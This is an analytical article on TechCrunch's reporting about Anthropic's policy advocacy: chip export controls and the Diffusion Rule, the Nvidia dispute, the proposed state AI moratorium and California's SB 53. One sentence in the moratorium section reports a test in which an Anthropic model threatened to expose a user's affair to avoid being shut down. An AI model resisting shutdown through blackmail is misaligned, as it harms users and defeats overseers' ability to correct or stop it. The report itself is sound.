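# TechCrunch's coverage of Anthropic's public policy advocacy

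## TechCrunch and its reporting on Anthropic's policy work

TechCrunch is an American news site that covers startups and the technology industry. Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models and tries to persuade governments to regulate AI in particular ways. Since early 2025, TechCrunch has reported on Anthropic's advice to the White House, its support for tighter export controls on AI chips and for a California safety law, and its disputes with the chipmaker Nvidia and Trump administration officials.

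### The site and its owners

Michael Arrington and Keith Teare, partners at Archimedes Ventures, founded TechCrunch in June 2005. It publishes breaking news and analysis for investors and startup founders. Axios' *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* (2025) ranks it among the most influential technology sites in Silicon Valley.

TechCrunch has always had close ties to the industry it covers. It ran Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, from 2007 to 2015, and still runs Disrupt, an annual conference where young companies pitch to judges for a $100,000 prize. In 2011 critics objected that Arrington was investing in companies the site wrote about, and the controversy ended with his departure. Yammer, an internal messaging service for companies, won the top prize at a TechCrunch conference in 2008. Its co-founder and chief executive, David Sacks, served as President Trump's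 AI adviser from January 2025 to March 2026 and became Anthropic's main opponent in the White House.

AOL bought TechCrunch in 2010 for about $25 million, Verizon acquired AOL in 2015, and the private equity firm Apollo bought Verizon's media business in 2021 and renamed it Yahoo. On 21 March 2025 Yahoo announced that it was selling the site to Regent, an investment firm that had bought the publisher of PCWorld and Macworld earlier the same week. The parties did not disclose the price. Axios reported that the deal needed no regulatory review, which the law normally requires above roughly $100 million, so the price was probably lower than that.

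The sale happened in the same month as the first two headlines discussed below. The later headlines, under the new owner, were sharper, but the events had also become sharper, which is enough to explain the change. TechCrunch's decision to close its paid subscription, TechCrunch+, in 2024 may matter more than the sale. A free news site depends at least partly on traffic, and headlines bring traffic, which is a reason to treat a verb like "stuns" with caution.

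### A company that sells AI and asks for rules on it

Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies, like OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable AI models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 after disagreements there about safety. They included Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026.

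Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10 to 25 per cent, and the company asks governments to regulate the kind of product it sells. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for more transparency at frontier AI developers and for export controls on advanced chips, and against federal laws that would override state AI laws. Anthropic later said that the group could not spend the money on election advertisements.

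People commonly read this combination in two ways. On the friendly reading, a developer that thinks its technology is dangerous cannot solve the problem by holding back alone, because its competitors would carry on. A rule that binds all of them removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. On the hostile reading, this is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by imposing costs on smaller rivals that cannot afford lawyers and compliance staff. The motives could also be mixed, and nobody outside the company can observe them directly. Outsiders can check whom a given rule would burden, which varies from rule to rule.

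### Export controls and preemption

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces them for AI chips. The rules define the controlled chips by technical measures, such as how many calculations a chip can perform, and list the destinations that require a licence. Sellers apply to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

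Because the rules use thresholds, a manufacturer can design a chip that falls just below them. Nvidia did this with the H20, which it made for sale to China under earlier controls. Much of the dispute over chip policy is therefore about where to set the thresholds, which countries the rules should restrict, and how well BIS can catch smugglers.

Export controls affect Nvidia and Anthropic differently. Nvidia loses a chip sale each time a licence is refused, while Anthropic, which buys computing power, loses no chip sales and may gain if Chinese competitors have less hardware to train on. Amodei publicly defends the controls on security grounds, arguing that democracies should keep a lead in AI over authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute that argument, though opponents can cite it. In September 2025, however, Anthropic announced that it would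 stop selling its own products to groups with majority Chinese ownership, which loses it customers.

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so when Congress legislates on a subject it can override state laws, which is called preemption. Congress may set a national standard and forbid states to depart from it, so that companies follow one set of rules instead of up to fifty. Or it may forbid states to act without replacing their laws. The 2025 proposal for a moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, raised the second possibility, and Anthropic opposed it. SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, is the kind of state law that preemption could override.

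Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules slow companies down and burden small ones most. Opponents reply that Congress has been slow to pass any AI legislation, so banning state laws would in practice leave few laws at all. Someone can consistently support a single federal standard and oppose a moratorium that comes without one.

### The headlines

This account is based on TechCrunch's headlines, independent reports and primary documents, not on the text of TechCrunch's articles. The table lists the main headlines on Anthropic's policy work and the event that prompted each story. The last three are later and concern how Anthropic governs itself more than what it asks of government, but they are relevant to whether outsiders can trust its advice.

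| Month | TechCrunch headline | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website" | A watchdog, the Midas Project, noticed a change |
| March 2025 | "Anthropic submits AI policy recommendations to the White House" | A document from Anthropic |
| April 2025 | "Anthropic suggests tweaks to proposed U.S. AI chip export controls" | A document from Anthropic |
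| May 2025 | "Nvidia takes aim at Anthropic's support of chip export controls" | An attack by an opponent |
| September 2025 | "Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53" | A document from Anthropic |
| October 2025 | "Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates" | Attacks by opponents, to judge by wording and date |
| October 2025 | "Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering" | An attack, then a statement by Amodei |
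| January 2026 | "Anthropic's CEO stuns Davos with Nvidia criticism" | Remarks by Amodei |
| September 2026 | "Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is … Accenture?" | An announcement by Anthropic |
| October 2026 | "Anthropic says it's committing 5% of its shares to a 'public benefit fund'" | An announcement by Anthropic |
| October 2026 | "Who's really in charge at Anthropic after the IPO?" | Probably Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public |

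The selection makes TechCrunch look more like a policy publication than it is. Much of its writing on Anthropic is ordinary trade news, such as "Anthropic hires OpenAI co-founder Durk Kingma" (October 2024) and "Anthropic launches Opus 5" (July 2026). Its headline on the company's first funding round, in May 2021, ended with "$124M to burn".

### What set the stories off

Three of the eight headlines up to January 2026 stem from documents that Anthropic chose to publish: its recommendations to the White House, its comments on chip controls and its endorsement of SB 53. Anthropic prompted these stories by releasing documents it wanted people to read, so it chose the timing and supplied the material, though reporters could add objections and context.

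Only one of the eight stories began with an outsider checking on the company. In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others accepted voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration proposed. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the Midas Project found in early March 2025 that Anthropic had deleted these commitments from its website. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company still intended to honour them. The deletion might have gone unreported without the Midas Project, since a company has little reason to announce that it has taken down a page. One case is too few to estimate how often such changes go unnoticed, but coverage that depends mostly on announcements will tend to miss them.

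The stories that began with an attack are harder to sort, because each attack responded to something Anthropic had said. Nvidia criticised Anthropic in May 2025 over a position the company had set out in April. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* traces at least three steps in the October exchange. Clark published the written version of a talk. Sacks then publicly accused the company of making "woke AI" and of pursuing regulatory capture. Amodei answered with a long statement on Anthropic's website, saying that its models are not politically biased and that it supports American leadership in AI and the country's AI startups. Amodei's statement can fairly be called a reaction to an attack, but the description fits the whole quarrel behind "claps back" less well, because it began with Clark's text.

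The Davos headline of January 2026 fits none of these types, because Anthropic's chief executive was himself criticising another company, Nvidia. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which may partly explain why the remarks drew notice.

### The wording

TechCrunch has used both "quietly removes" and "endorses" to describe Anthropic's actions on AI safety rules. "Quietly" makes an edit to a website sound close to concealment. The word has some basis, since the news came from a watchdog. People of Color in Tech used it too. But websites often change without an announcement, and "quietly" implies that this change deserved one.

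Someone who skims the phrase "removes … commitments from its website" may also conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments, which the facts don't support. Clark replied that the company would keep them. Removing a promise from a public page is different from breaking it, though it does make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its word, even if the company keeps the promise.

Anthropic has since maintained a page, *Voluntary Commitments*, that distinguishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from its Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP, updated in February 2026, is its voluntary safety policy. The framework, from December 2025, is what it uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. The distinction affects whether a company can drop a commitment "quietly". A company can revise a voluntary promise whenever it likes, but under SB 53 a large developer that changes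 its published safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law covers catastrophic risks and would not have protected, say, a commitment on discrimination.

"Endorses", like "submits" and "suggests", is a procedural verb that gives the company's position without judging it. The contrast with "quietly removes" probably reflects how the news came out. The headlines use a neutral verb when Anthropic announced something and an adverb when someone else found it. A change in TechCrunch's attitude between March and September 2025 is a less likely explanation, because the two March headlines already differ in the same way.

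From October 2025, TechCrunch's headlines use verbs that suggest a fight ("spooks", "claps back", "stuns"), with "takes aim" an early example in May. Their grammatical subject also shifts from Anthropic to its chief executive. This reflects a real change, since the company was by then in an open dispute with the White House, but it also makes a policy disagreement look like a personal contest. TechCrunch's headline on one statement by Amodei has him hitting back at a charge of fear-mongering, while 404 Media's presents the same statement as a promise to the administration, made under pressure over "woke" AI. The two headlines give different impressions of who had given ground, and readers would have to read the statement to find out.

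The headlines leave other questions open. "Tweaks" suggests that Anthropic wanted small changes to the chip rule, but only the submission can show how small they were. "Endorses" doesn't indicate what the company thought of earlier drafts or whether it attached conditions. The headlines also don't show whom the reporter called, how much space the article gave critics, or whether Anthropic had a chance to comment. The wording may not even be the reporter's own, because editors often write headlines and news sites sometimes change them after publication.

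## Recommendations to the White House and chip export controls

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, the new administration's strategy for the technology. Anthropic replied on 6 March. Its submission contained the chip proposals that brought the company into conflict with Nvidia eight weeks later.

### The submission of March 2025

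Anthropic (2025) based its requests on a forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any computer interface a human can, and work through complex tasks alone for days or weeks.

Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It also wanted NIST, the federal standards agency, to write national security tests with the intelligence agencies. To show why these were needed, Anthropic reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic said developers should later be required to test their models if evidence of critical risks emerges, but that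 the government first needs the means to gather that evidence.

Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips, including the H20. It also wanted restrictions on exporting certain model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. (In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's own models.) Anthropic's requests on laboratory security follow from the same concern, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets what the restricted chips were used to produce. It proposed classified channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new security standards for computing clusters.

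Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year, with faster permits and the use of federal land. It also wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. In *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, Jones (2025) counted six recommendations, the last of which was to update the economic data the government collects.

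Some of these requests would help Anthropic's business directly, since the company needs electricity and sells AI to government agencies. Government testing would add little burden, as Jones pointed out, because Anthropic already submitted models voluntarily. The submission names the Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule on chip exports, and proposes a change to it, although Jones wrote that Anthropic did not cite the rule.

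The White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. The table follows the account that Anthropic published the same day.

| Request in March | The Action Plan, as Anthropic described it |
|---|---|
| Government testing of models | Affirms the testing work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI Safety Institute's successor |
| Tighter chip controls | Endorses denying advanced computing power to adversaries, though the administration had just reversed its H20 controls |
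| Laboratory security | Strengthens "security coordination" |
| 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Speeds up permits for power and data centres; Anthropic mentions no numerical target |
| AI in federal agencies | Tackles budget and procurement obstacles and promotes defence use |

Other AI companies also wanted electric power and government customers, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the plan. Anthropic and the plan agreed most on how the government should help the industry, and less on how it should restrict the industry. Anthropic said it would have liked the plan to include more on public reporting of safety tests, and it objected to the H20 decision.

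### The removed commitments

On the day Anthropic sent its advice, People of Color in Tech reported the Midas Project's discovery that the company had removed the 2023 commitments. The missing text included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images remained. Jack Clark said the company would honour the commitments, acknowledged that the edit had caused confusion, and promised a fix.

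In its submission to President Trump's White House, Anthropic openly asked the administration to preserve an institute that the Biden administration had created. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not dropping Biden-era promises before it wrote, though the timing could suggest that it was. Anthropic now keeps archived versions of its commitments page for each half-year since January 2025, which makes later deletions easier to spot.

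### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Under its general requirement, anyone exporting the most advanced AI chips to any country would need a licence unless an exception applied.

The rule identified these chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their TPP was high enough relative to their area. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

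What happened next depended on the buyer's country:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence once they had certified how they would use the chips.
- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore. Each country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, converts this into 49,901 H100s.
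- **Tier 3** was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. BIS would presume that it should refuse licences.

Tier 2 countries could obtain chips beyond the basic cap in three ways. BIS could double the cap for a country whose government gave security assurances. A company that passed a strict security review received its own allowance, which would reach about 320,000 H100s per country in 2027. Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or 1,699 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

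Anthropic objected to that last exception. It valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and warned that smugglers could split a large purchase into several small ones. It also wanted countries with a high smuggling risk to sign an agreement with the US government before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Thirty orders of 1,699 chips, worth about $1.2 billion in total, would exceed that threshold without BIS reviewing any of them.

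However, the loophole was narrower than this arithmetic suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the allowance to each final owner per calendar year, not to each order, so 30 full orders in one year would have required 30 different owners. The exception covered only direct sales and excluded companies with a Chinese parent. Each owner had to certify that it was within its limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export. BIS would have learned of the purchases, but only after the chips had left.

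A smuggler would therefore need a set of shell companies that hid their common ownership. Anthropic gave evidence that Chinese firms set up such companies in third countries. A lower allowance would make the scheme more work (with an allowance of 500 chips, it would take just over 100 owners), but BIS would still need investigators who could link the companies to one another.

### The three changes Anthropic proposed

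Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, asked for three changes:

1. Tier 2 countries with secure data centres should be able to obtain more chips by signing agreements with the US government. They would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies working with the Chinese military.
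2. BIS should lower the 1,700-chip allowance. Anthropic named no new figure and left that to the committee of four agencies that reviews end users.
3. BIS should get more money and staff for enforcement.

TechCrunch's headline fairly called these proposals "tweaks", and the first would even loosen the rule for some countries. Anthropic mainly asked the government to keep the rule in force while making any changes, because a pause would give Chinese firms time to stockpile chips. It pointed out that they had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the administration restricted that chip in April.

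### "Tall tales"

Anthropic summarised its comment the next day in a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). To show that smuggling was a serious threat, it mentioned people "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". (GPUs are graphics processors, the family of chips to which the H100 belongs.)

Nvidia responded within two days. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in the ways Anthropic described. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025) quotes another line from the response: "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." That comes close to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in October.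 Anthropic stood by its submission and called smuggling and shell companies a well-documented problem.

Both incidents happened. The woman with the fake baby bump crossed from Macau into mainland China in 2022, claiming to be five months pregnant. Liu reports in *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* that customs officers found 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones taped beneath the silicone. The processors appeared to be a desktop model popular for gaming. Anthropic could have known this, because the article it cited in a footnote names Intel processors in the title.

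Hong Kong Customs found the lobsters in April 2023 in a car it stopped at the bridge to Macau and the mainland. The driver had declared the car empty, but it held about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards", worth about HK$600,000 in total. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* and The Register identified the cards from the official photograph as Nvidia's Quadro K2200, an entry-level model with 640 processing cores. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* described them as ten years old. A K2200 has a TPP of around 40, about one per cent of the 4,800 threshold.

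As far as the photographs show, neither haul contained controlled AI chips, and the smugglers were more likely avoiding import taxes than export controls. Nvidia was wrong to imply that Anthropic had made the stories up, but right that they provide little evidence about AI hardware. Some press reports added to the confusion. TechRepublic, for example, wrote that Anthropic had described hidden "AI chips", when Anthropic's words were "processors" and "GPUs".

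Anthropic's full comment included other examples of varying quality. It cited a South Korean company that sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million. That is about $226 a chip, compared with roughly $23,500 for an H100, so these can hardly have been top AI processors. A case in Singapore was far more relevant. Prosecutors there alleged fraud over $390 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips, and Anthropic linked the servers to DeepSeek. The blog post referred only in general terms to cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the smuggling examples involving baby bumps and lobsters got the attention.

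### Huang's testimony

Nineteen months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded the general point in testimony before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

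Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025, a month after the "tall tales" statement. Huang said that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, it had the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the boxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, and he said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He added that Nvidia had since developed software to help locate its chips.

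The testimony supports Anthropic's claim that smuggling occurs, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China or whether the Diffusion Rule would have stopped them. Singapore was in tier 2, so a large buyer there would have needed a licence or approved status. That would have given BIS a chance to investigate, though a dishonest buyer might still have passed.

### The case against controls, and Anthropic's reply

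Nvidia also objects that export controls help its foreign competitors. Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025 that controls were pushing American chipmakers out of China, the world's largest market, and that the Diffusion Rule would force a similar retreat elsewhere. In his view, customers would buy their chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, instead. By this argument, controls reduce American companies' sales and fund the competitor that will eventually make the controls useless.

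CSIS extended the argument to tier 2 countries. Since the caps were fixed amounts of processing power, they allowed fewer chips as each chip improved. CSIS estimated that a country's cap of 50,000 H100s equaled about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. It expected Malaysia to suffer most and warned that countries kept a generation behind might build their own alternatives or turn to openly available Chinese models.

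Anthropic replies that China will try to replace American chips whatever the United States sells. Addressing a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025) argued in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the Chinese government wants independence from foreign suppliers and would buy American chips only until its own were ready. He thought the same had happened with 5G telecoms equipment, where Western technology filled China's gaps until its firms could crowd out their rivals. He also said that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that makers probably produced around a hundred times as many of them.

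The disagreement is about whether access to Nvidia chips would slow Huawei down. If Beijing will fund a domestic industry regardless, exports mainly add to China's computing power in the meantime. But exports also weaken Huawei if it depends on customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. Chhabra's figures show that China has a shortage now, which makes each exported chip more valuable to it, but they don't show how quickly the shortage would end under either policy.

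Anthropic's evidence that controls have already worked is also mixed. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, who called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. His statement carries some weight because he had little reason to flatter American policy. Anthropic also cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the computing power behind Chinese models had grown more slowly since late 2021. But BIS imposed its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, so they cannot have caused the start of that slowdown.

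Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls beyond weakening its Chinese competitors. It wrote in its comment that a chip shortage was limiting American laboratories, and that there were not enough chips and grid components to build AI infrastructure both in the United States and abroad in the near term. Chips that Nvidia can't sell abroad may therefore become available to American buyers, including the cloud companies that supply Anthropic. Anthropic openly presented building at home as a purpose of the rule.

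### Chip controls since May 2025

The Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. The withdrawal made Anthropic's three proposed changes to the rule moot, although Congress and the administration could still give BIS more money.

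The administration restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, as Anthropic had asked, but reversed itself by July. Anthropic objected to the reversal on technical grounds. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. That speed limits how fast a trained model can run, and newer "reasoning" models improve when they can do more computation on each question.

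The next dispute was over the more powerful H200. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell generation out of China and urged it to refuse H200-class chips too. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, provided their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, about 15,800, and falls below both limits. The bureau can still refuse an application. Amodei's criticism of Nvidia at Davos, the subject of TechCrunch's "stuns" headline, came that same month.

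Remote access is a newer concern. A Chinese developer doesn't need to import a chip if it can rent time on one in a data centre abroad. The Diffusion Rule partly addressed this by making tier 1 buyers who used its main exception promise not to rent companies from outside tier 1 enough computing power to train the most advanced models. That safeguard ended with the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that a new BIS rule, in effect since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Two weeks after it took effect, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang by citing reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony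 Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

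## State AI laws, from the proposed moratorium to SB 53

Two months after Anthropic sent its advice to the White House, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Dario Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, and the Senate removed it from President Trump's budget bill on 1 July 2025. That September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law of the kind the moratorium would have made unenforceable.

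### How the moratorium would have worked

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), written by a group that opposed the plan, reprints the moratorium's text. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill defined the last of these as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence a human decision. That definition would include an ordinary formula for scoring loan applicants.

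The House text exempted laws with criminal penalties and laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI. It also exempted general requirements that treated AI like comparable tools, but it linked this condition to the one about deployment with "and", so a court could have read the exception as covering only laws that met both conditions.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democratic opponent of the moratorium, noted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states could still have passed AI laws. They would have had little reason to, however. Her list of affected laws includes Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination, bans on rent-setting software, and the right of people shown in sexual deepfakes to sue. SB 53 carries only civil penalties, so the moratorium's exception for criminal laws would not have covered it.

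The Senate needed a different design because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures by simple majority, and the Byrd Rule restricts provisions that mainly concern other policy. So Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband. States that wanted part of a new $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. CFO Dive reported that the Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version on 21 June.

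Cruz's office said that only the new money was at risk, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). Bullock and Arnold (2025) disagreed in *The AI Moratorium*, pointing to a clause that let the Commerce Department withdraw any BEAD grant from a state that broke the conditions, including grants from the $42.45 billion it had already awarded. A state that took a small part of the new money and later enforced an AI law could lose all its BEAD funding. The conditions could also apply to a state that refused the new money, if the department withdrew an old grant for poor performance and then awarded it again.

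An equal split among fifty states would give each state $10 million of the new money and about $850 million of the old. California could have kept its AI laws at little cost if Cruz's office was right, but few states could have afforded to keep theirs if Bullock and Arnold were right.

### The argument over a ban

Supporters of the moratorium mainly objected to the cost of complying with many different laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was very difficult to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz presented the pause as a victory for small businesses and "Little Tech", meaning startups.

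The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* adds that a patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws would make it harder for American firms to compete with China. Axios wrote that the pause could override "dozens of laws", so the larger figure probably includes bills that states had not passed.

Amodei replied in June 2025 in an article, "Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook". He opened with a test in which Anthropic's latest model threatened to reveal a user's affair unless the user dropped plans to shut it down. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes most of his argument. He accepted that inconsistent state laws could be a burden, but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. He wrote that without a federal plan, the country would have "no ability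 for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

He proposed that Congress and the White House set a national transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and disclose what they had done to make the models safe. States could meanwhile pass narrow transparency laws, which the federal standard would later replace.

Amodei's argument answers only part of the case for the ban. He wrote about a handful of frontier developers, while most of the laws on Cantwell's list affect ordinary businesses that sell or use AI. Those businesses have the strongest complaint about fifty sets of rules, and his proposal would do little for a startup that sells hiring software in several states. His point about how fast AI is advancing is a good objection to the ten-year term but a weaker one to preemption itself, since a state law can also be out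 of date within two years.

### The compromise and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of performers' voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

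In a second commentary titled *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition would probably cancel the exemptions. The ELVIS Act, for example, places almost all of its burden on AI companies. The R Street Institute expected the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws. Both readings suggest years of lawsuits, and Arnold and Bullock thought companies could probably sue states directly.

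Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

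The vote count overstates how unpopular the moratorium was among senators. Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise failed, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. But opposition in the states was broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium.

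### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill to regulate frontier developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The table draws on the enacted text of SB 53 and on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which describes both bills.

| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, enacted) |
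|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Main duty | Take set precautions before training and release | Publish one's own precautions and follow them |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; developers must be able to shut the model down | No ban on release |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
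| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model with $100 million of training compute could have reached $10 million. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to its strict standards for basic uses of a large model. He then appointed a group of academics and other experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 puts some of the report's recommendations into law.

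Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was lukewarm. In July 2024, it offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. After the legislature made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. A year later, the company was harsher than Amodei had been, referring to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

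### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below that, so it would not have counted as large in 2025, but it does in 2026.

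Most duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

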